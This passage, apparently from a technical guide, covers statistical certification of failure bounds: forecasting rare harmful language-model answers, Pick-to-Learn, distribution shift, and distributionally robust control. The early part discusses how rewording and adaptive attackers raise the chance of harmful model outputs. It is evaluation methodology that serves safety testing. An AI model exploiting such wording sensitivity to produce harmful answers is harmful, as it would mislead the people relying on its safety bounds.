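Each estimate also applies to only one exact wording of a prompt. Angell and colleagues found that harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Testing a bound on the model's answers to users therefore requires a realistic mix of wordings and enough answers to each.

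In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict how likely a harmful answer would be for the riskiest request among many they had not tested. For each tested request, they calculated the probability p of a harmful answer and converted it to the score −ln(−ln p). Extreme value theory suggests that the highest scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of requests, so they fitted a line to the ten highest scores and extended it.

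One study used between 100 and 1,000 requests about dangerous chemicals and biological substances to predict the highest probability that any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 would produce a harmful response. Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one particular harmful text, which takes little compute to calculate. When the study used 900 requests to make forecasts for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

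Across all settings, 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error.

The forecasts help find models that need more work, but errors of this size make them weak evidence that a model meets a tight bound. They also rely on later requests coming from the same distribution as the tested ones, and an attacker who learns from failed attempts changes that distribution.

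### Certifying with the data that trained the system

A designer with 1,000 recorded runs can't train a controller on all of them and then certify it by applying the failure-free test to the same runs. The controller could memorise a safe response to each recorded gust of wind, pass on all 1,000 runs and fail in the next gust it meets.

Choosing among finished policies causes the same problem in a milder form. Suppose a team gives 100 policies the 59-run test, each on separate runs, and each policy has a true failure rate slightly above 5%. Each has about a 4.8% chance of passing, so there is a 99% chance that at least one passes. By the union bound, testing each policy at δ = 0.05/100 restores 95% confidence for the whole group, but this takes 149 clean runs per policy instead of 59.

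The usual solution is to keep some data out of training. Every run kept for the test makes the certificate stronger and may make the policy worse. Paccagnan and colleagues offer a method, Pick-to-Learn, that uses all the data for both purposes. It works with any training algorithm:

1. Start with some initial policy and an empty training set.
2. Among the recorded runs outside the training set, find the one on which the policy does worst.
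3. If the policy meets the requirement even on that run, stop. Otherwise, add the run to the training set, retrain and return to step 2.

If the method stops after adding ten of 1,000 runs, the finished policy depends only on those ten and works on the other 990. Those 990 runs would be a test set if the algorithm had not chosen which runs to leave out. A crude way to correct for this choice is to apply the union bound to every possible group of ten runs, which limits the exceedance probability to about 5.6% at 95% confidence.

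Paccagnan and colleagues prove a better limit. With N recorded runs and k in the final training set, it is the ε between k/N and 1 that solves

(δ/N) · Σ (from m = k to N − 1) [C(m, k)/C(N, k)] · (1 − ε)⁻⁽ᴺ⁻ᵐ⁾ = 1.

For k = 10, N = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is about 2.2%. It holds for any distribution of runs, if the recorded and future runs are independent draws from that distribution.

A separate test would need only about 140 clean runs to support 2.2%, so Pick-to-Learn doesn't always give the tighter certificate. The method is most useful when data are scarce and a few runs are enough to train a good policy. If training needs several hundred runs, the limit becomes too high to be of much use.

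An extension bounds the probability of exceeding each of several thresholds. The designer trains the policy once, with any stopping rule, and then counts the unused runs above each threshold. For each threshold, k in the formula becomes the size of the training set plus this count. If the r thresholds are fixed beforehand, all the bounds hold together with confidence at least 1 − rδ.

For example, a designer who wants 95% overall confidence across five thresholds can set δ = 0.01 for each. Suppose the training set has ten runs, none of the remaining runs costs more than 25, and 20 of those remaining runs cost more than 15. The probability that a run costs more than 25 is then at most about 2.5%, and the probability that it costs more than 15 is at most about 5%. Raising the confidence for each threshold from 95% to 99% increases the limit at 25 only from 2.2% to 2.5%.

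One dataset can give an upper limit on much of the cost curve, but it provides little information about the far tail. The limit here is 2.5% even for a threshold that none of the 1,000 runs exceeds, because the ten training runs always count.

### When operating conditions change

All these methods certify the system for the mix of runs that supplied the data. Let P be that distribution of runs and Q the distribution in later operation. The total variation distance t between them is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any event. Exceeding the threshold is one such event, so if the system meets the bound under P,

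Q(C > c) ≤ α + t.

This increase can be very large. Suppose 1% of runs are of a kind that never occurred before, and the system fails in all of them. The distance is 0.01, and the exceedance probability rises to about 0.01. A bound of 10⁻⁶ is then wrong by a factor of about 10,000, however carefully the team established it.

Checking for such a change takes about as many runs as testing the system again. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in a million runs are of a new kind, a team has to observe about three million runs under the new conditions, the same number that the failure-free test requires for α = 10⁻⁶.

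A limit on how much more common each kind of run becomes is more useful. If no run becomes more than k times as likely, then no event does either, and

Q(C > c) ≤ kα.

For example, when the share of foggy episodes doubled from 4% to 8%, the exceedance probability of the car that failed in every foggy episode also doubled. With α = 10⁻⁶ and k = 10, the exceedance probability under Q is at most 10⁻⁵, which might still be acceptable. However, any finite k requires that a run with probability zero under P also have probability zero under Q, so no value of k covers a drone that trained only by day and now flies at night.

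### Requiring the bound for a set of conditions

A designer who expects conditions to change can include this in the specification. A distributionally robust specification requires

Q(C > c) ≤ α for every Q in D,

where D, the ambiguity set, contains all the distributions of operating conditions that the system has to cope with. It is easy to confuse D with the allowed set. D contains distributions of things like wind and traffic, whereas the allowed set contains distributions of cost. Together with a given policy, every distribution in D produces a distribution of cost, and all of these have to be in the allowed set. Adding distributions to D makes the specification stricter, while adding them to the allowed set makes it looser.

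In *A Dynamic Game Approach to Distributionally Robust Safety Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, Yang (2017) studies a system that must stay within a safe region at every step despite random disturbances. One of his choices for D, the set of possible disturbance distributions, fixes the properties engineers can estimate, such as the range, mean and variance, and leaves the rest open. He treats the problem as a game in which, at each step, the controller acts and an imagined opponent then picks the worst distribution in D. In his numerical tests, the resulting policy was robust to errors in the assumed distribution, while a standard policy was not.

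*Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines D by distance from a central distribution, usually one based on recorded data. It uses the Wasserstein distance, which in its simplest form is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. Making every gust 0.1 m/s stronger gives a distance of 0.1 m/s, and so does making 1% of gusts 10 m/s stronger. Unlike a limit on k, this definition allows gusts of a strength that nobody has recorded.

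If α is small, the permitted distance must be small too. Suppose a drone fails in any gust of 15 m/s or more, and recorded gusts never exceed 12 m/s. To cause a failure, the opponent has to move probability by at least 3 m/s, so with a permitted distance of θ, the failure probability for one gust is at most θ/3. A bound of 0.01 allows θ = 0.03 m/s, which careful measurements might justify. If the bound is 10⁻⁶, θ can be only 0.000003 m/s, and no set of wind records could justify a distance that small.

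The game can also be too pessimistic. If the distribution of gusts is unknown but fixed, an opponent who changes it at every step is stronger than the real wind. Chen and colleagues accept this because a version with a fixed unknown distribution would be intractable. Justifying the size of D is the larger problem. Sinha and colleagues say it is often unclear how large such a set should be, and leave the question to the engineers who know the application.

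Data from a new environment can help show whether a system meets the bound there. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) first uses runs from a known environment to estimate a range for the probability of each kind of error a vision system makes, then calculates the highest failure probability, β, that these ranges allow. It next uses runs from the new environment and Bayesian statistics to find the probability, 1 − γ, that the error probabilities there lie within the same ranges. Wider ranges increase this probability but also raise β.

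The two numbers need careful reading. If β = 0.01 and γ = 0.1, the failure probability is at most 1% provided that the new environment fits the ranges, and there is a 10% chance that it doesn't. Since the system might then fail every time, the overall probability that the next run fails could be as high as

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 10.9%.

If the team knew nothing about how the system behaves outside the ranges, it would need a γ below 0.001 to keep this total below 0.001.
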